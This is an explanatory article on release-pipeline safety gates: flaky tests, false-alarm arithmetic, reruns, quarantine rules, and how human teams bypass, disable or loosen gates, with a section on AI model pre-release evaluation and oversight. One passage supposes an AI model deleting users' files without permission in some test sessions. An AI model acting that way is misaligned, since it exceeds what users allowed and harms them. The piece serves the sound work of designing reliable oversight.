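# Why slow or unreliable safety gates in release pipelines get bypassed or disabled, and how organisations design around it

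## What a safety gate is and where it sits in a release

A safety gate is a check whose failure stops a release until someone fixes the problem or overrides the check. Software companies run these checks on each new version of a program before customers get it. AI developers run them on new models, for instance to find out whether a model would help a novice make a biological weapon or break into systems outside its task. Most of this testing is automated, though people still do a good part of it for AI models. The gate tests the release candidate, which is the exact version of the software or model that someone proposes to release. If a team changes even one setting after testing, it has a new release candidate that it hasn't tested.

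A gate is a blocking check, meaning that it can stop the release. Many other checks are advisory and only report their results. A test that the program starts is usually blocking, while a measurement that the new version uses 3% more memory is usually advisory and may go unread. The same test can be either, depending on what the organisation does when it fails, so changing one line in a settings file can turn a gate into a report that nobody has to act on.

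### From a code change to its users

Tests run at several points between writing a change and releasing it to users. *Continuous Integration*, Tannenbaum's chapter on Google's testing practice, gives an example from Takeout, the Google service that lets users download copies of their data. Takeout's engineers ran one program in several configurations, each for a different product. A flag (a setting) added for one configuration would stop another's servers from starting, and the team found out at the next day's deployment.

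Presubmit checks run before an engineer merges such a flag into the shared code. At this stage, the Takeout team built small temporary copies of its configurations and tested whether every server started. This prevented 95% of server breakages caused by bad configuration and halved nightly deployment failures. Longer tests run later because Google's rule of thumb is to run only fast, reliable tests before the merge.

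Post-submit checks run after the merge, on the combined code. They are needed even if every presubmit check is perfect, because two engineers' changes to different files can each pass alone but break a test when combined. Tannenbaum calls this a mid-air collision and reports that it happens most days at Google's scale. Takeout's end-to-end tests, which exercise the whole service through test accounts, run at this stage every two hours. They used to run once a day, so there are now about a twelfth as many changes to suspect when a test fails.

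Next, an automated process assembles the release candidate from the code, configuration and dependencies that have passed so far. The candidate includes our engineer's flag as well as the code, since many faults in live systems come from configuration. The team then retests the candidate in a series of test environments, because something may have gone wrong in the assembly. Engineers also sometimes patch a candidate late, so it no longer matches anything tested earlier.

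A staged rollout follows, giving a small share of users the new version first. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a guide for engineers who run large services, calls that small share the canary and the rest the control. If a new version fails 20% of the requests it receives, releasing it to 5% of traffic limits those failures to 1% of all requests (0.20 × 0.05). If the canary's error rate differs too much from the control's, the pipeline pauses and restores the old version.

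Monitoring continues after the release reaches all users. The Takeout team runs the same test suite against the live service as against new builds, which helps it tell its own faults from those of other Google services. Monitoring at this stage is too late to prevent a release and can only trigger a rollback.

### From a training run to a public model

AI models pass through a similar sequence, but the stages are less clearly separated. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from developers' documents, which describe intentions better than practice.

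Training produces checkpoints, saved copies of the model at successive moments, and testing can begin on those. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tracking flags for misbehaviour during reinforcement learning (training by reward) and using them in decisions about whether to continue. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes a stricter rule that would put a gate inside training. It says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI presented this as early guidance, with a framework still to come.

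For the tests before release, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out an unusually explicit procedure. (OpenAI was rewriting the document by August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so details may have changed.) It runs roughly as follows:

1. Automated evaluations measure proxies for dangerous capability in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI fixes in advance the scores that would suggest a dangerous level.
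2. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a review body of OpenAI leaders. It can find that the model has crossed a capability threshold, find that it has not, or ask for more evidence.
3. More evidence means "deep dives", such as laboratory studies, outside evaluations, or experts who try to draw harmful behaviour out of the model.
4. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before deployment. One that reaches "Critical" needs them already during development. The group reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides.

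Crossing a capability threshold raises the requirements a release has to meet, rather than stopping it outright as a failed software test would. The gate is meant to catch dangerous capabilities that lack sufficient safeguards, and people have to judge what counts as sufficient when deciding on the release.

Outside testers enter at various points, and OpenAI summarises their findings in system cards, the reports published with its models. In November 2026 the company agreed to give four organisations deeper access, including to checkpoints and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the access is very narrow and that only two of the four seem free to talk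 to employees. As OpenAI describes the arrangement, the assessors evaluate and publish, which makes them an advisory check however deep their access. Review bodies can also bring in outsiders. Since April 2026 Anthropic has let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body separate from management, request external review of the company's risk reports.

A developer's own staff usually use a model before the public does. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* separates research, internal deployment and external deployment. It lists sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) for research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal deployment, and protection against misuse for external deployment. Developers differ on which tests must come before internal use. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one developer reported that outside tests of scheming and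 cyber-offence, among others, came before broad internal deployment, while another reported that its outside tests came after. This order is important for a model that can attack computer systems, because a gate before public release does not prevent harm that begins during internal use.

Assessment can continue after release, as it does for software. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists post-release monitoring and investigations of serious incidents among its sources of evidence.

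### False alarms and missed faults

Two kinds of error can occur at a gate. A false alarm occurs when the gate fails a candidate that has none of the faults it tests for. A missed fault occurs when a candidate with a real fault gets through, either because the gate passed it or because someone dismissed the failure. Dismissing a correct failure counts as a missed fault because the fault can still reach users.

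Changing the threshold for failing a canary reduces one of the two errors but increases the other. Suppose the current version of a service fails 0.1% of requests. With a threshold of 0.11%, ordinary variation will often stop good versions. With a threshold of 5%, a version that fails 4% of requests, forty times the normal rate, goes out to everyone. To reduce both errors, the team needs better evidence from more traffic, a longer run, or a measure closer to what it cares about. Google gives processor usage as an example of a poor measure, since a new version can use more of the processor without any user noticing.

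(Engineers also write of "false positives" and "false negatives", and the terms are a mess. Tannenbaum uses "false positive" in one place for a problem that would never show up in production, and in another for a test that passes when it should have failed.)

A flaky check sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same version. A typical example is a test that calls another company's server and fails whenever that server is slow. Flakiness can let a faulty candidate through as well as block a good one. Teams can quarantine a flaky check, which means it still runs but no longer blocks releases while its owner repairs it. The server test, for example, would still report its results every night, with an engineer's name and a repair ticket attached.

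If the test machine crashes halfway through a run, or an evaluation has covered only 12 of 500 cases, the gate should report an inconclusive result rather than a pass or a fail. OpenAI's assessment of its model Astra was inconclusive at first. The company said that Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, then ran further evaluations and concluded in *Path to Astra* that it did.

### Why the average wait misleads

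Gates also take time, and teams tend to quote the average, which can hide long waits. Suppose a gate runs 100 times. Ninety runs take 10 minutes, five take 30 minutes, four take two hours, and one hangs for eight hours. The total is 2,010 minutes, so the average is about 20 minutes, even though most runs took half that and one took a full working day.

Percentiles describe this better. Here, 95% of runs finish within 30 minutes (the p95) and 99% finish within two hours (the p99). Tail latency is the waiting time of the slowest runs. If every run on another gate took exactly 20 minutes, that gate would have the same average as the first, but its p99 would also be 20 minutes, so people could plan around it.

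Long delays are more common when a gate consists of many checks, because the release candidate has to wait for the slowest. If ten independent checks run in parallel, and each has a 5% chance of exceeding its own p95, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. At one release a day, the person releasing sees a delay about two days in five, even though each check's owner sees one only about one day in twenty.

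### How a gate loses its force

A safety gate can become ineffective in at least five ways. People usually think of someone switching it off, but some of the other ways are much harder to spot.

- One release bypasses it. A bypass means releasing one candidate without the gate's verdict or against it, as when an engineer copies a fix to the servers by hand at midnight. The gate still stands for the next candidate. An override is a bypass that the rules provide for, with a named person responsible. Tannenbaum describes emergency pushes at Google, for which the team builds from the latest code and runs only a minimal set of tests. With a duty manager's name on the decision, such a push is an override.
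- Somebody disables it. Disabling means switching a check off, or making it advisory, for all later candidates. Takeout's engineers could do this by commenting out a test, which takes seconds, and Tannenbaum notes that the failure then becomes too easy to forget.
- The threshold loosens. A team that raises the permitted error rate from 1% to 5% keeps its gate and catches less. OpenAI wrote a rule for loosening into its 2025 framework: if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, that it announces the change, and that it stays more protective than the other developer.
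- A class of releases becomes exempt. Under the same framework, models that OpenAI distils or fine-tunes from one below the High threshold ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to expect a significant gain in capability. This is sensible enough for small updates. It does depend on somebody suspecting the gain without the full tests that would measure it.
- The testing time shrinks. The gate stays formally in place, with less evidence behind each verdict. Google warns that a canary which ends after a handful of queries gives no useful signal for a service with varied traffic. For AI models the shortage is of days: SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests biological capabilities, received four business days with Astra after agreeing on five, under a standard that says at least 20 are often necessary, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is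 safe* (2026).

Bypassing or disabling a check usually leaves a trace in some log. But if a team loosens thresholds, grants exemptions or shortens tests, the record can still show that every candidate was tested and passed. An organisation that counts only its bypasses will therefore underestimate how much protection it has lost, possibly by a lot.

People sometimes bypass a gate because it is slow or unreliable, and sometimes for reasons unrelated to its performance. If a team switches off a canary in a quiet month after its tenth false alarm, the false alarms are enough to explain the decision. If a fast, accurate gate reports a real fault and a manager ships anyway because a competitor launches on Thursday, the cause is pressure to launch. Many cases will be mixed. When a team skips an eight-hour test because the launch is four hours away, either a faster test or a later launch would have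 avoided the bypass. It helps to ask whether the same people would have respected a faster, more reliable gate under the same deadline, and whether they would have respected the existing gate with no deadline. Engineers can repair a gate that is slow or often wrong, but they can do much less about a manager who will not accept a correct failure result.

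## How false alarms lead staff to ignore a gate and then switch it off

Staff usually stop trusting a gate in stages. Small error rates in individual checks add up until the gate stops most good release candidates. People then learn that a failure usually means nothing, so they rerun the gate or dismiss the result, and sooner or later they dismiss a real fault. Eventually someone switches the check off, often for reasons that look sensible at the time.

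### How small error rates add up

Suppose a gate consists of 200 checks, and each fails falsely on 0.5% of its runs. The engineer who owns one of these checks sees about one false alarm in every 200 runs and has little reason to worry. But a release candidate has to pass all 200 checks. The probability that a sound candidate does so is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the gate stops about 63% of sound candidates. Ten such checks would stop about 5%, fifty would stop 22%, and a thousand would stop more than 99%.

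If the team wants its 200-check gate to stop no more than 5% of sound candidates, each check can raise a false alarm only about once in 3,900 runs. A rate that low is hard even to measure, because an engineer who ran one check ten times a day would wait about a year, on average, for the first false alarm.

This calculation holds only if the checks fail independently, and real ones often don't. If all 200 checks query the same unreliable server and fail together whenever it is down, the gate stops only 0.5% of sound candidates and shows 200 failures each time. In a comment under *Where do our flaky tests come from* (2017), a Google blog post on the company's test data, its author noted that some tests at Google exercise the same system or share much of the same framework, so their results are not always independent. Most gates probably fall between full independence and all checks failing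 together.

### What Google's figures are shares of

Google has published several figures for how common flaky tests are, and they differ because each is a share of a different total.

Micco (2016) reported in *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* that about 1.5% of all test runs gave a flaky result and that almost 16% of tests had some flakiness. If flaky tests ran about as often as the others, an average flaky test would have given a flaky result on roughly 9% of its runs.

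A year later, Google found that about 63,000 of its 4.2 million tests, or 1.5%, had a flaky run in the course of a week. This is far below 16%, at least partly because the count covered only one week. A test that flakes once every two months has "some flakiness" but appears in only about one weekly count in nine. Google may also have changed how it counted.

Micco reports that about 84% of the transitions from pass to fail in Google's test system involved a flaky test. The system records these transitions so that someone can find the code change responsible. The figure is not the share of failures that were false, because a test that a code change has broken goes from pass to fail once and then keeps failing until someone repairs it, while a flaky test can go from pass to fail every day. A flaky test can also fail because of a real fault. But the person on duty has to investigate these transitions,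 so the 84% is probably the closest of the figures to what staff experienced.

A typical project had about 1,000 tests, all of which had to pass before release. Micco calculated that, at the 1.5% rate, around 15 of them would fail on each attempt. Google put a lot of effort into fixing flaky tests, but engineers introduced new ones about as fast as others fixed the old ones.

In *Testing Overview*, a chapter of *Software Engineering at Google*, Adam Bender gives a lower rate of around 0.15% and says that, in Google's experience, tests begin to lose their value as flakiness approaches 1%. The 1% figure is a practitioner's rule of thumb with no data attached, although people often repeat it as a threshold. Judging by the arithmetic above, no single percentage seems able to suit every gate. A ten-check gate with a 1% rate per check stops about 10% of sound candidates, which a team might tolerate,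 but a project with 1,000 independent tests would see at least one false failure in 78% of its attempts even at Google's 0.15%.

### Why most failures can be false

Whether a failure deserves belief depends on more than the gate's accuracy. It also depends on how many candidates are bad in the first place. If p is the share of bad candidates, d the share of those that the gate catches, and f the share of sound candidates that it stops, then

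share of failures that are real = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

Take 10,000 candidates, of which 1% are bad, and a gate that catches 90% of the bad ones. It correctly stops 90 candidates. The number that it wrongly stops depends on the false-alarm rate:

| False-alarm rate | Real failures | False failures | Share of failures that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 90 | 6,237 | 1.4% |
| 10% | 90 | 990 | 8% |
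| 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 10 | 90% |

The top row uses the gate with 200 checks from the earlier example. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, someone who dismissed every failure without reading it would be right eleven times out of twelve. Even at 1%, a failure is about as likely to be false as real.

As a team's code improves, a larger share of its gate's alarms are false. Suppose only 0.1% of 10,000 release candidates are bad. A gate with a 10% false-alarm rate might correctly stop 9 of the 10 bad candidates, but it would also stop 999 good ones, so fewer than 1% of the candidates it stops would be bad. A careful team can therefore have more reason to distrust its gate than a careless team using the same checks.

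None of this justifies ignoring the failures. If each one takes an hour to investigate, the team at a 10% false-alarm rate spends twelve hours for every real fault it finds. That time is well spent if the fault would have let customers read one another's messages, but excessive if it would have misaligned a button. But the engineer on duty today spends those hours, while the benefit goes to users who will never know about it.

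### What staff do with failures they distrust

Parry, Kapfhammer and colleagues (2022) collected 170 responses from software developers for *Surveying the Developer Experience of Flaky Tests*. Just over half saw flaky tests at least once a month. Respondents said they most often reran the build when they met a flaky test, an action that scored an average of 2.67 on a scale from 0 (never) to 3 (often). Attempting a repair came second at 2.41, and all other actions scored far lower.

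Developers get into the habit of rerunning failed builds because the rerun so often passes. Parry and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 75 million build logs from Travis CI, a testing service, in which 47% of the failed builds that developers restarted by hand then passed. Each time this happens, the developer learns to treat the failure as harmless, whether or not it was.

The survey also suggests that people who see more flakiness take failures less seriously. Respondents rated, again from 0 to 3, how far they agreed that flaky tests make them more likely to ignore failures that might be genuine. Those who encountered flaky tests at least monthly averaged 2.32 and the others 1.96, the largest gap for any of the eight effects surveyed. The first group also reported taking no action more often (1.40 against 0.91) and attempting repairs less often (2.23 against 2.64).

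These differences are modest and self-reported. Parry and colleagues recruited through social media and a regional business forum, could not verify that respondents were developers, and make no claim beyond the people they surveyed. The causation could also run the other way, since teams that neglect repairs will end up with more flaky tests. Most likely it runs both ways, so flaky tests and neglect would each make the other worse.

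Habchi, Haben and colleagues interviewed 14 practitioners with experience of flaky tests for *A Qualitative Study on the Sources, Impacts, and Mitigation Strategies* (2021). Ten complained of wasted time. One described a startup where all five original team members knew which test was flaky. As the company grew, they had to keep explaining to new colleagues that its failures weren't real, and so taught them which failures to ignore.

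Another worked on a project whose tests failed during the first five days of every month because they handled time incorrectly, so on those days she could not tell whether her changes had broken anything. Five of the 14 said that flakiness made the tests or the product less reliable. One of them said that people start ignoring flaky tests and then introduce real bugs.

Micco considers dismissing failures human nature and compares it to airline pilots ignoring an alarm on the Boeing 737. Hospitals call the same habit alert fatigue or alarm fatigue. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, though, dismissing failures is a good bet even for an alert person with other work to do, so habit isn't needed to explain it.

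### Real faults among the dismissed failures

If staff dismiss failures without investigating them, they dismiss real ones at the same rate as false ones. Suppose a gate catches 90% of bad candidates, but staff dismiss 80% of its failures unread. It then prevents only 18% of bad releases (0.90 × 0.20). A less sensitive gate that catches 70%, and whose failures staff investigate 90% of the time, prevents 63%. These dismissal rates are invented, but they show why a team can prevent more bad releases with a less sensitive gate if it raises fewer false alarms.

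People respond to alarms better when they can quickly tell real failures from false ones. Many developers think they can. In Parry and colleagues' survey, developers agreed least with the statement that the two are difficult to tell apart, giving it an average score of 1.76 out of 3.

*The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures* (Haben, Habchi and colleagues, 2023) used nine months of records from Chromium, the open-source browser project that Google largely maintains, covering 10,000 consecutive builds (assembled versions of the browser) and about 200,000 tests. When a Chromium test fails, the system reruns it up to five times. If the test passes on any rerun, the system labels it flaky and lets the build continue. If every rerun fails, the system blocks the build, and the researchers counted these failures as triggered by real faults.

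They then trained a program on the first 8,000 builds to predict which tests are flaky from the words in the tests' code, a popular method among researchers. On the last 2,000 builds, 99.2% of the failures it labelled flaky really were flaky (its precision). But it also labelled 1,768 of the 2,320 failures triggered by real faults (76.2%) as flaky.

Both numbers can be true because real failures were rare. The test period contained 217,503 flaky failures, so a program that labelled every failure flaky would have had a precision of 98.9%.

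The 76.2% includes two kinds of mistake. For 56.2 percentage points, the program wrongly labelled a test flaky when it had no record of flakiness in the training data. For the other 20 points, the test was sometimes flaky, but this time it had failed because of a fault. A perfect detector of flaky tests would also make the second kind of mistake, as would an engineer who dismisses a failure with "oh, that test is always flaky". One of Habchi and colleagues' interviewees described a company tool that scores tests on their history, and liked that she could get on with her day when it rated a test 90% flaky.

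Haben and colleagues next trained programs on individual failures instead of on tests. These missed fewer real faults, but the improvement had a price:

| What the program learned from | Real failures labelled flaky | Flaky failures labelled real | Share of real failures among those left to investigate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests, by the words in their code | 76% | 2,435 | 18% |
| Single failures, by the words in the test's code | 20% | about 18,900 | about 9% |
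| Single failures, with running time and past flakiness added | 42% | about 2,800 | about 32% |

The last column and the approximate counts are calculated from the rates in Haben et al. The second program misses the fewest faults, but about ten in eleven of the failures it leaves for staff are false, which is almost the same situation as with the gate that has a 10% false-alarm rate.

The 76.2% is a share of failures, and one fault can trigger many failures. The researchers also applied the program to old records, while Chromium itself relied on reruns, so the figure doesn't measure the share of faults that Chromium shipped. Haben and colleagues acknowledge that some of the "real" failures may have come from flaky tests that happened to fail on every rerun. The results cover only one project's Linux tests and one family of prediction methods.

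In the same study, 897 (38%) of the 2,343 tests that revealed a fault at some point also flaked in some other build. In 1,766 (73%) of the 2,415 builds with a real failure, every test that revealed the fault had a record of flakiness, so a team that ignored all tests with such a record would have had no warning in those builds.

Firefox developers often released builds despite failing tests, and *The impact of failing, flaky, and high failure tests* (Rahman and Rigby, 2018) links those failures to more crashes for users. Builds that passed every test had a median of two crash reports. Among builds with one or more failing tests, the median was 508 for Beta (the trial version) and 291 for Production.

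These differences are in the expected direction, but they are suspiciously large. Ignored test failures alone are unlikely to multiply crashes by 250. A browser build with two crash reports may have had very few users, and builds with failing tests may contain larger or riskier changes. The study shows an association between releasing with failed tests and crashes, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

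### When a flaky check has found a real fault

Some engineers argue that a flaky check may be correctly detecting a fault that appears only some of the time. If two parts of a program occasionally write to the same file at once and corrupt it, a good test of that program will occasionally fail. By the definitions used here, the test is flaky but its failure isn't a false alarm, because the candidate does have the fault.

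Intermittent test failures can come from real bugs in the product. One interviewee told Habchi and colleagues that products which themselves misbehave intermittently are quite common, and that companies publish them. Another described a test she considered flaky, which involved memory problems. Her team had noticed the problem because a customer complained, and she then reproduced the bug by rerunning the test many times.

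It is less clear how often a flaky test reveals a bug in the product. In the discussion under its 2017 post, Google said that when a stable test became flaky and one of its teams could trace this to a specific code change, the cause was a product bug one time in six. There is no account of how the team gathered the data, and the figure covers only tests that started out stable, which may be a minority. Habchi and colleagues cite a study of 55 Java projects in which 75% of 245 flaky tests were already flaky when developers added them. Of their own 14 interviewees, three named the code under test as a source of flakiness and eleven named outside factors such as hardware and operating systems. But nine named poor coordination between parts of the system, and some of those failures could affect users too.

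Even one in six is a higher share of real faults than the 8% in the earlier example, so a test that has recently become flaky deserves more attention than an average failure at such a gate. A commenter on Google's post said that, in his experience, very stable test suites found few bugs and flakier ones found more. He suspected that stabilising a test can remove what made it useful. This is an anecdote, and complicated code could also explain the pattern, since it tends to produce both more bugs and more flakiness. But it is a reasonable warning against treating a lower flake rate as an improvement in itself.

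The objection is a good argument for investigating flaky failures, but a much weaker one for letting them block releases. The same commenter's team used its consistent tests for release decisions and its noisier ones to look for bugs, where people had time to study the results statistically. Quarantine rests on a similar idea, although Micco warned that it could easily hide a real fault of this kind. If a flaky check stays in the gate, people trying to release something see its rare true failures mixed in with many false ones.

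### From ignoring a check to disabling it

Developers seem to disable flaky tests less often than they rerun them, at least by their own account. In Parry and colleagues' survey, the average score was 0.94 for deleting a flaky test and 0.93 for marking it to be skipped, both close to "rarely". Four of Habchi and colleagues' 14 interviewees mentioned removing flaky tests permanently, and five mentioned ignoring those that were uncommon and caused little trouble. Bender describes Google engineers who worked around slow or unreliable tests, some by skipping them entirely when submitting changes.

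Disabling checks can do a lot of damage even if it happens rarely, because a disabled check affects all later release candidates, while a rerun affects only one. An engineer who reruns a test a hundred times and then deletes it has chosen deletion in only one case out of 101, but every later candidate will go without that test.

Switching the gate off can also be reasonable by that point. If staff dismiss every failure of a check, the check prevents nothing and only delays releases. Deleting it removes no protection, because the team already lost that when it stopped reading the failures. Deletion does end the prospect of repair, because the weekly failures at least reminded somebody that the check needed work.

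Several of Habchi and colleagues' interviewees thought that the damage spreads to other checks. Three said that developers add and accept flaky tests more readily in a system that already has many. One of them added that, in the worst case, people write fewer tests to have fewer problems. The gate then misses faults that the unwritten tests would have caught, even if nobody disables it.

These studies cover the stages separately, and none follows a single gate from its first false alarm until someone switches it off. The arithmetic follows from its assumptions, and there is good evidence that people dismiss alarms, but the evidence that they then disable the gate comes from a survey, interviews and the accounts of experienced engineers.

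## Keeping the verdict trustworthy: reruns, quarantine and inconclusive results

If most of a gate's failures are false, asking staff to take them more seriously won't help much. The gate has to become more trustworthy. A trustworthy gate reports a failure only if the candidate has a fault, and a pass only if the test ran to the end and found none. If the test breaks down, the gate reports an inconclusive result. No gate manages this every time, but teams can get closer with reruns, quarantine and repairs, though each has drawbacks.

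### When the test itself breaks down

Suppose a gate has to download a library before it can test anything, and the download fails. If pass and fail are the only possible verdicts, both are wrong. A failure sends an engineer looking for a bug that isn't in her code, and a pass releases a candidate that nobody has tested.

Breakdowns like this are common. Ge and Zhang (2026), in *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions*, collected records of almost 4.9 million builds from 1,960 open-source Java projects on GitHub's testing service. They counted a build as flaky if some part of it both failed and succeeded on the same code. Flaky tests caused 65% of the failures in these builds, network trouble caused 16%, and libraries that the build couldn't fetch caused 6%. So more than a fifth of these failures probably gave no information about the code.

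A failure can also be correct even if it disappears on a rerun. Ge and Zhang read 35 cases that they traced to settings outside the code. In 16 of them, the change had broken a project rule, for instance because it lacked a required label or approval. The rerun correctly passed after someone added the label or approval.

GitHub Actions records cancelled, skipped and never-started builds as separate outcomes. A team still has to decide which outcomes let a release through, and a safety gate should accept only a completed, successful run.

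After an inconclusive result, the gate can retry on another machine. If two or three attempts are inconclusive, it should alert whoever maintains the test machines, since the developer who made the change can't repair them. The candidate has to wait in the meantime, which feels much like a false alarm to someone with a deadline. Slack's *Handling Flaky Tests at Scale* describes an early system that looked up each failed test's history on a central server. When the server was down, test jobs failed and developers couldn't merge their changes.

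Sometimes the candidate causes the breakdown. If a new version uses so much memory that the test machine crashes, a gate that retries until one run completes will let the fault through. A control run on a version known to be good helps show whether the candidate is at fault. *Athena* (Shah, 2019) describes a system at Dropbox that reruns failing tests on the latest version that passed every test. If a test fails on that version too, the new change is probably not to blame. For example, the test may use a discount that has since expired. But if the old version runs normally and the new one keeps crashing the machine, the team should treat the crashes as a failure.

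### What a rerun removes and what it hides

The easiest way to reduce false alarms is to rerun failed tests. Suppose a test fails falsely on 2% of its runs and the gate accepts a pass on the second attempt. The gate then stops a sound candidate only if both runs fail, which happens in 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%, of cases. Only the failed tests run twice, so the extra machine time is small.

But reruns also hide real faults that appear only some of the time. If a fault makes a test fail in half of all runs, and the gate reruns a failed test up to five times, as Chromium's does, the gate stops the candidate only if all six runs fail. The probability of that is 0.5⁶, or 1.6%, so the faulty candidate passes 98.4% of the time.

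Other rules strike a different balance between the two errors:

| Rule | Sound candidates stopped | Candidates stopped if the fault shows in half of runs |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 2% | 50% |
| One rerun after a failure; a pass clears it | 0.04% | 25% |
| Up to five reruns after a failure; any pass clears it | almost none | 1.6% |
| Always six runs; any failure stops the release | 11% | 98.4% |
| Always six runs; two failures stop the release | 0.6% | 89% |

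The last two rules need six runs for every candidate, so they use six times as much machine time as a single run. Requiring two failures out of six is a decent compromise for a test that takes seconds, but it uses a lot of machine time for a test that takes hours.

All these figures assume each run is independent of the one before. If half of a test's false alarms come from outages that outlast the rerun, one rerun lowers the false-alarm rate from 2% to only about 1%. *230,439 Test Failures Later* (Alshammari, Ammann and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier study in which the rerun feature of Maven, a common tool for building Java programs, confirmed only 23% of flaky failures as flaky.

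Ge and Zhang had better results, with 99% of the flaky jobs in their preliminary analysis passing within five reruns. One likely reason is that GitHub Actions gives each job its own virtual machine, so a rerun starts with a cleaner environment. The 99% figure also excludes flaky jobs that never passed. Ge and Zhang read the logs of 50 jobs that had failed all ten reruns and judged four to be flaky.

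GitHub's *Reducing flaky builds by 18x* (2020) describes a way to learn more from the same number of reruns by changing the conditions each time. GitHub's system reruns a failed test three times:

1. In the same process, with nothing changed. If the test now passes, the cause is probably chance, or two operations that sometimes happen in the wrong order.
2. In the same process, with the clock moved forward. If the test passes only then, it probably contains a mistake about time, such as assuming that February has 28 days.
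3. On a different machine. If the test passes only there, another test has probably left something behind that interferes with it.

GitHub's rerun method automatically identified 90% of flaky failures, up from 25% with its older methods. It also gives the developer who has to repair the test a clue about the cause. But GitHub then lets the build pass, so an intermittent fault in the product can still get through, because a rerun can show that a failure is intermittent but not whether the test or the product is at fault.

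Reruns also take time. In Ge and Zhang's data, half of the builds that developers reran took at least two hours from the start of the first run to the end of the last, compared with two minutes for other builds. Reruns alone can't explain this difference, because the median computing time was also 51 times higher and a single rerun should only about double it. Developers must have been rerunning builds that were much larger to begin with.

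### Where one bad outcome is enough

For some faults, a later pass shouldn't cancel a failure. Suppose a test checks whether one customer can open another's messages, and it fails in one run out of six. If the log shows the wrong customer's messages on the screen, the fault exists, and the five passes only show that it is intermittent. The same goes for an AI model that deletes a user's files without permission in one test session out of a hundred. In both cases the variation is in the candidate, not the test, so users will encounter it too. At that rate, the model would delete files without permission in about 10,000 of every million sessions.

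When a gate tests for faults of this kind, a person should read the log after a failure and check that the test environment was set up properly and that the scoring was right. If the bad outcome was real, the failure stands however many reruns pass, though reruns are still useful for estimating how often the fault occurs. If the environment was broken, the result is inconclusive and the team repeats the run.

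This rule requires somebody to investigate every failure, so it works only for a small number of checks that rarely raise false alarms. It also doesn't make rare faults any easier to find, since six runs would reveal a fault that occurs in 1% of runs only about 6% of the time. If a team can tolerate a bad outcome at some low rate, it should set that rate before the test and plan enough runs to measure it.

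### Rules for a quarantine

Without firm rules, a quarantine easily turns into a place where teams leave flaky checks and forget them.

The rule for quarantining a check should require evidence that the check is flaky. Slack's first system assumed that any test with little history was flaky and hid its failures, so a developer could merge a new test that was broken and the gate would still pass. Uber classifies a test as unstable after one failure in a set number of recent runs, but permits several timeouts because it deliberately tests on machines with limited resources. Uber's teams can also mark a test as "critical", which keeps it running on every change however flaky it is. This seems sensible for checks on severe faults, where losing the check for even one release could be worse than the false alarms.

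New checks can go through a trial before they are allowed to block anything. A reader commenting on Micco's post on flaky tests described first running every new test in a loop for a week. A ten-minute test would run about 1,000 times, enough to expose a 0.5% flake rate with near certainty. The loop could still miss a test that fails only at the end of the month.

Every quarantined check also needs a named owner and an expiry date. Uber found that under its earlier system, many flaky tests were ignored and nobody was accountable for them. Its current system files a ticket with a deadline for the team that owns the test. GitHub assigns a flaky test to whoever last changed it or the related code before the flakiness began, but only once the test has disrupted enough work. It adopted this threshold after finding that only 0.4% of its flaky tests had failed 100 times or more.

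A deadline for repairing a quarantined check has little effect unless missing it has a consequence. The check could start blocking releases again while still flaky, or a named person could delete it and record why. Both outcomes are unpleasant, which gives the owner a reason to repair the check in time.

A check should keep running while it is quarantined. Slack's second system switched off a test after a single failure and filed a ticket, so strictly speaking it disabled tests rather than quarantining them. A few months later, developers had trouble restoring them because the failures were hard to reproduce or the product had changed. Uber points out that when flaky tests are skipped, an engineer who submits a fix can't tell whether it worked, and may even have broken the test completely. Uber therefore lets engineers tag a change so that the skipped tests run on it.

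*Taming Test Flakiness*, by the project-management software company Atlassian, describes how the company keeps running quarantined tests on a schedule or in a separate pipeline, and returns them automatically after a healthy period. That period has to be long, because a test that still fails on 2% of its runs has a 67% chance of passing 20 times in a row. It takes about 150 straight passes to bring that chance down to 5%.

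Running the checks doesn't guarantee that anybody reads the results. Ziftci and Cavalcanti, in *De-Flake Your Tests*, warn that a test that has begun to fail every time can go unnoticed among the flaky ones in an optional suite. A quarantined check that goes from failing occasionally to failing every time should therefore trigger its own alert.

A cap on the number of quarantined checks prevents what Tannenbaum calls a growing pile of disabled, old tests. If a team quarantines ten checks a week and repairs six, it will have more than 200 in quarantine after a year. With a cap of 20, the team reaches the limit after five weeks and has to repair or delete one before adding another. Staying under the cap takes development time, probably at an inconvenient moment.

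Finally, something has to replace the protection the gate has lost. Dropbox treated merges and releases differently. When a test fails more than once within a few hours, the system ignores it for new code changes but still counts it towards the release until the test has been classified as flaky or not. This lets developers keep merging without allowing a broken version to ship. Once a check is fully quarantined, its owner might write a narrower test for the same fault, arrange manual testing, or extend the canary. If nobody can name a replacement for a check on a severe fault, the check should probably stay in the gate.

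### What companies report

Several companies have automated this work and published the results. All the figures are self-reported, and none comes from a controlled comparison.

| Company | Reported result |
|---|---|
| GitHub | Commits with a flaky build fell from 1 in 11 to 1 in 200 |
| Slack, mobile apps | Test job failures fell from 57% to 4% in seven months |
| Atlassian | The system rescued more than 22,000 builds and identified 7,000 flaky tests |
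| Uber | Retries fell greatly; about 1,000 of 600,000 tests in its largest codebase are flaky |

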